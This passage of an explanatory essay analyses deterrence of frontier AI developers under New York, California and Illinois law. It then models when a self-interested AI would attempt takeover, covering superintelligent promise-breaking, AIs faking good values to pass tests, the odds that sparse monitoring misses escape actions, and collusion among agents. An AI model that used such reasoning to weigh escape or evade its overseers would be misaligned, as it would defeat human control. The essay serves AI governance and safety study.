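| Maximum fine | Threshold if the developer loses the gain | Threshold if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation) | 91% | none is enough |
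| $3 million (later violations) | 77% | none is enough |
| $10 million (first violation, before the amendment) | 50% | 100% |
| $30 million (later violations, before the amendment) | 25% | 33% |

One cover-up might involve several violations, such as hiding an incident, publishing a false statement and ignoring the safety plan. The section does not specify how to count violations that are discovered together. If a court treated one as a first violation and three as later ones, the fines could reach $10 million.

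Penalties that rise with each offence work best when the enforcer detects nearly every offence. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating always saves a player one year in jail. Each recorded offence adds a fixed amount to the player's penalty for cheating again. If that amount is 0.4 years, the player no longer gains from cheating after three recorded offences.

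Harré assumes that the authority records every offence. If it records only one in four, the penalty must exceed four years to have the same effect. The penalty gets that long only after 11 recorded offences, and a player has by then committed 44 on average. Rising fines also do little to stop a developer that needs to break a rule only once.

A developer that is caught usually loses more than the fine. Customers may cancel contracts, researchers may leave, and legislators may pass stricter laws. If exposure costs the developer $40 million in these ways, its threshold falls from 91% to about 20%. If the developer also keeps the gain, the threshold is about 24%. Deterrence under the RAISE Act may therefore depend mainly on how customers, staff and investors react. Their reactions are hard to predict, and customers with no better supplier may do nothing.

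Losing permission to operate would be a much heavier penalty. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges. Unless a court also ordered it to stop, a developer could operate without a statement for a year by paying $365,000 plus those charges.

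The possible harm is far larger than any of these sums. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum first fine is a thousandth of that amount. Like a fine for using a substandard chemical tank, it punishes the unsafe practice before anyone is hurt, so it can do some good without matching the damage. But it can't give people the assurance they need when one successful breach could be disastrous, as in Gan's example.

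The developer also writes the safety plan that the state can fine it for breaking. A self-interested developer would promise as little as the rules allow, and would word its promises so vaguely that a violation would be hard to prove.

### Who checks the developers

California's SB 53 has a similar penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with no higher maximum for repeat offenders (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has the same maximum fines as New York's law. The three laws differ more in how they help the authorities find violations than in their penalties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

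| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes, including an anonymous reporting channel |

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat used to do, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois rules include none of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, such as random assignment and payment from a central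 fund.

Illinois does more to preserve evidence. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so later investigators can check the auditor's work. This helps avoid the problem Strulovici described, in which the last investigator can say anything because no evidence is left. But the copy the developer publishes and sends to the state may leave out trade secrets and security details.

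A developer could also refuse to have an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first refusal. Officials would almost certainly detect the refusal, since no report would arrive. But if an audit costs more than $1 million, a developer that doesn't care about its reputation saves money by skipping it.

Audits deter developers more when being caught would lose them more money. Suppose audits raise the chance of detecting a violation from 10% to 30%. That is enough to deter a developer that would lose $40 million on top of a $1 million fine, because its threshold is about 20%, but not one that faces only the fine and has a threshold of 91%.

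Employees may notice violations that an auditor misses. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets employees covered by its whistleblower rules sue an employer that retaliates against them. In Illinois, large developers must let safety staff report concerns anonymously, give those staff monthly updates and pass the reports to directors every quarter. Fines under the Illinois bill go into a state fund, so an employee who reports a violation gets protection but no reward. Even a 30% share, the most that whistleblowers usually receive under the False Claims Act, would be only $300,000 of a $1 million fine.

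New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If the developer hides such an incident, the state can fine the company, but the fine doesn't solve the problem of punishing the model.

### When the offender is an AI system

A fine has no effect on an AI system that owns nothing, but people can still shut the system down, retrain it or deny it computing power. These measures may matter to a system that pursues goals, because they would make it less able to achieve those goals.

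Suppose an AI values seizing resources and getting away with it at 100, continuing to do as people ask at 10, and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. Its threshold is (100 − 10)/(100 − 0), or 90%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the payoffs.

| What changes | Success (T) | Cooperation (C) | Failure (R) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| The AI expects to be shut down anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
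| Cooperation brings more | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Punishment is harsher | 100 | 10 | −80 | 50% |
| Success is worth less to the AI | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| People can no longer stop the AI | 100 | 10 | 100 | none is enough |

These numbers describe a purely self-interested system, which real AI systems may not be. The numbers still help in comparing proposals, because researchers disagree about which payoffs people can change and for how long.

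### Promises from a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people could not punish a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they consider a deal with a young AI that people could still shut down. People would let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to spend a good share of its resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

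Once the AI has become powerful enough, it has what it wanted and nobody can take it back. Like a player in the last round of a repeated game, it has no future cooperation to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

An AI that could make a binding promise would still have to convince people that it had done so. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone offered a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one is worth nothing, so she gains on average only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If salesmen can see that she knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones. An AI could offer people tools for checking whether it was honest, but they would then need a way to check the tools.

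Two superintelligences might be able to trust each other by examining each other's reasoning, as FairBot does in a simple form. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can't read an AI's mind well enough to do this. People would also have to predict how a much more capable successor would think, since the young AI would make the promise but its successor would have to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to how most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

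All this assumes that one AI becomes so powerful that nobody can respond to a betrayal. If several AIs of similar strength developed together, one that cheated people would still have to deal with the others and might lose their trust. This would help people only if the other AIs cared how it treated people, and AIs that could verify each other's promises might prefer deals that left people out.

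Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their promises, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people, so their argument does not rule out deals with such systems.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) begin with AIs that are at least as capable as humans but may still benefit from them. Under existing law, these AIs would be their developers' property. A company whose AI shared 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AI would expect this and have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to shut it down quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other, even though both would be better off at peace.

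They argue that threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little, because it expects to be shut down however it behaves. C and R are then both 0, so the threshold is 100%. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI might receive computing power for its own projects in return for finding a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from each such deal, and courts could enforce it. But courts could not enforce a single contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

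The value of this trade depends on how much the AI cares about the future. If trade is worth 1 to it in every round and its discount factor is 0.99, all the trade is worth 100. If a successful takeover is worth 150 and a failed one is worth 0, the chance of failure must be at least 33% to deter the AI. With a discount factor of 0.9, trade is worth only 10 and the chance of failure must be at least 93%. Peace is safest when trade is worth more than a successful takeover, because a self-interested AI would then keep trading even if it was sure it could win.

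Whether trade could ever be worth that much depends on what people have to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may keep a comparative advantage even if AIs become better at every task, so an AI could gain by paying people to do some tasks while it spends its own time on more valuable ones. For example, an AI that can earn $1,000 in an hour of research does better to pay someone $15 for an hour of chores than to do them itself.

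This shows that the AI would gain from trade, but not that it would gain more than by taking what people own. If the land and energy that support the person doing the chores could earn the AI $500 an hour, seizing them would be far more profitable than saving an hour of its time. Property rights could also make a takeover easier, because an AI with its own money and computers would be harder to shut down. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a complete solution, and see them as a basis for imposing legal duties on AIs later.

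### Rewards and limits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests making cooperation more rewarding for AIs and making misbehaviour less likely to succeed. He is much more wary of punishing them, although in the table above a harsher punishment lowers the threshold as much as a better reward does.

One of his reasons is moral, since AIs may have interests that matter. He finds it especially disturbing to create such beings and then threaten them without giving them a fair way to leave. He also thinks that threats between powerful agents are very dangerous, because an agent that carries one out is deliberately making things worse for another. He is more open to withholding a reward from an AI that misbehaves. For example, if a plumber tries to steal from you, you can stop paying him without trying to hurt him.

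People might reward an AI with limited use of a secure set of computers or some control over what happens to its future copies. Both are useful for many purposes, so people can offer them without knowing exactly what the AI wants. They could also save a copy of the AI and reward it later, once they understood its goals better.

An AI has to gain more from the reward if it cooperates than if it doesn't. In the earlier example, raising the value of cooperation from 10 to 50 reduced the threshold from 90% to 50%. If an AI that tried to seize resources and failed also received the extra 40, the threshold would fall only to 83%.

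The AI also has to believe the offer. If it thinks the promise has only a 40% chance of being kept, cooperation is worth 26 to it on average and the threshold is 74%. AIs have reason to doubt real offers, because developers often test them with invented situations and users have made them false promises. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, in mid-2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to people who promised it $2,000, some of whom had no intention of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not make false promises to AIs, and Carlsmith suggests setting up a channel for communicating with an AI that nobody ever uses to deceive it.

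It is also hard to make misbehaviour less likely to succeed. If overseers check one action in 1,000 and an AI needs only five bad actions to escape, they have a 99.5% chance of checking none of the five. If it needs 1,000 bad actions, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one, but a fast AI might finish before anyone could respond. Carlsmith thinks the hardest problem is that a very capable AI could use plans that people would not have thought of or would not recognise as dangerous. People would need other capable AIs to help them watch it, and those AIs might collude with it.

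Rewards and limits work less well as AIs become more powerful. An AI that can take over can also take the reward it was offered. An AI that wants unlimited resources is among the most likely to want a takeover, and is also the hardest to satisfy. Carlsmith largely accepts this, and thinks rewards and limits are most promising for earlier, weaker systems, which could then help researchers learn how to give later ones safe motives. The plan depends on that research succeeding before AIs become too powerful for these methods.

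### Relying on values

Other people hope to train AIs to care about honesty or human welfare, so that they behave well even when nobody could punish them. This would lower the payoff from successful wrongdoing. If an AI disliked betrayal so much that getting away with it was worth only 5, less than the 10 it gets from cooperating, it would cooperate even if it could never be caught. Many people behave this way, including the students who left the other player's money alone when taking it carried no penalty.

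It is hard to tell whether training has given an AI good values. An AI that only pretends to have them will behave well whenever it thinks people are watching, and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Suppose 90% of trained systems have the intended values and always pass a test, while the rest recognise the test and pass it 80% of the time. A system that passes then has a 92% chance of having the intended values, only slightly higher than the 90% chance before the test.

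Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that trained values would last even if an AI had them at first. They think humans evolved a general dislike of lying because it was a simple way to protect their reputations, and that training would probably find a different shortcut for AIs. They compare the likely result to the human taste for ice cream, which evolution produced even though eating ice cream doesn't help people have children. An AI trained to keep its promises might end up wanting something that only resembled promise-keeping during training. AI training differs from evolution in many ways, so this analogy gives a reason for doubt but doesn't show that trained values must fail.

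Carlsmith recommends working on an AI's values, its opportunities and its rewards together, so that each can protect people if another fails. As with using several monitors, this works best if the failures are independent. They may not be, because an AI that is good at deception might both hide its real values and evade its overseers.

### When AI agents collude

People may also have to restrain groups of AIs that cooperate against everyone else's interests. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that in simulations, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without communicating or being told to collude. They examine five ways people fight collusion (sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance) and suggest a version of each for AI agents.

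Operators could penalise agents during training, take away their tools or exclude them from the most valuable transactions. Training penalties change an agent's behaviour directly instead of threatening it, much as training rewards changed the solver whose answers another model audited. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation that penalised pricing agents whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased, but the penalty applied automatically to every above-average price, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when collusion is hard to notice.

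Idowu and colleagues describe a version of leniency that could lead colluding agents to betray each other. An authority guarantees the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others cut theirs to punish it. Each agent then has reason to cut its price before the others do. If the scheme works, prices return to the competitive level and the authority never has to pay.

Agents might make false reports about competitors, or collude and then take turns reporting each other to collect rewards. An agent that learned to collude by trial and error may also be unable to confess, because it may not represent its behavior as collusion.

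Banning an AI agent does little to deter collusion if the agent can return under another name. Its owner could change 1% of the model and release it as a new one with a clean record. Suppose the owner gains 10 from collusion, but loses that gain and a further 100 if the agent is caught and banned. The chance of detection must then exceed about 9% to deter collusion. If the owner can avoid the ban by making a new version at a cost of 2, the further loss falls from 100 to 2 and the required chance of detection rises to about 83%. Operators could treat every new agent as a suspect, but as with new accounts in online markets, this would also burden honest newcomers.

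Tracing responsibility is difficult too. Agents built on the same model may charge the same price because they reason alike, without coordinating. Even if an investigator is sure that a group colluded, it may be unclear which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion. Penalising the companies that own the agents avoids some of this difficulty, but may punish a company for behaviour it neither wanted nor could have predicted.

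Idowu and colleagues also propose making collusion harder to learn. Agents could submit sealed bids, see one another's prices only after a delay, or change partners often. The paper cites a study in which collusion among language models fell when there were more agents and when the agents used different algorithms. These measures don't require anyone to identify the guilty agent, but they can also prevent useful cooperation. Most of the paper's proposals still need testing outside simulations.

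### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Groups of AI agents can also cause harm without colluding. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and Matthews (2026) compared single agents with teams on ten tasks that involved writing consulting proposals and on two software projects, a news recommender and a system for identifying patients who may have sepsis. Teams often behaved less safely than a single agent. The gap was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the more capable models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

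Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When problems arose, these agents more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as another agent's job. Asking agents to criticise each other's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably help.

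The result resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which a larger group can be less likely to stop a cheat. But in that game each person stays silent because speaking up would leave them worse off, and the study doesn't show that the AI agents considered what they stood to lose. They may just have been following a narrow description of their own part of the work. If so, a higher chance of punishment would not have addressed the cause.

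Two changes restored safety to the level of a single agent. One was to make a designated safety lead responsible for the whole system's safety, and the other was to have a coordinating agent publish a document setting out the safety requirements. A safety lead also makes it easier to find out who should have noticed a problem, but a team that relies on one agent for safety is vulnerable to that agent's mistakes.
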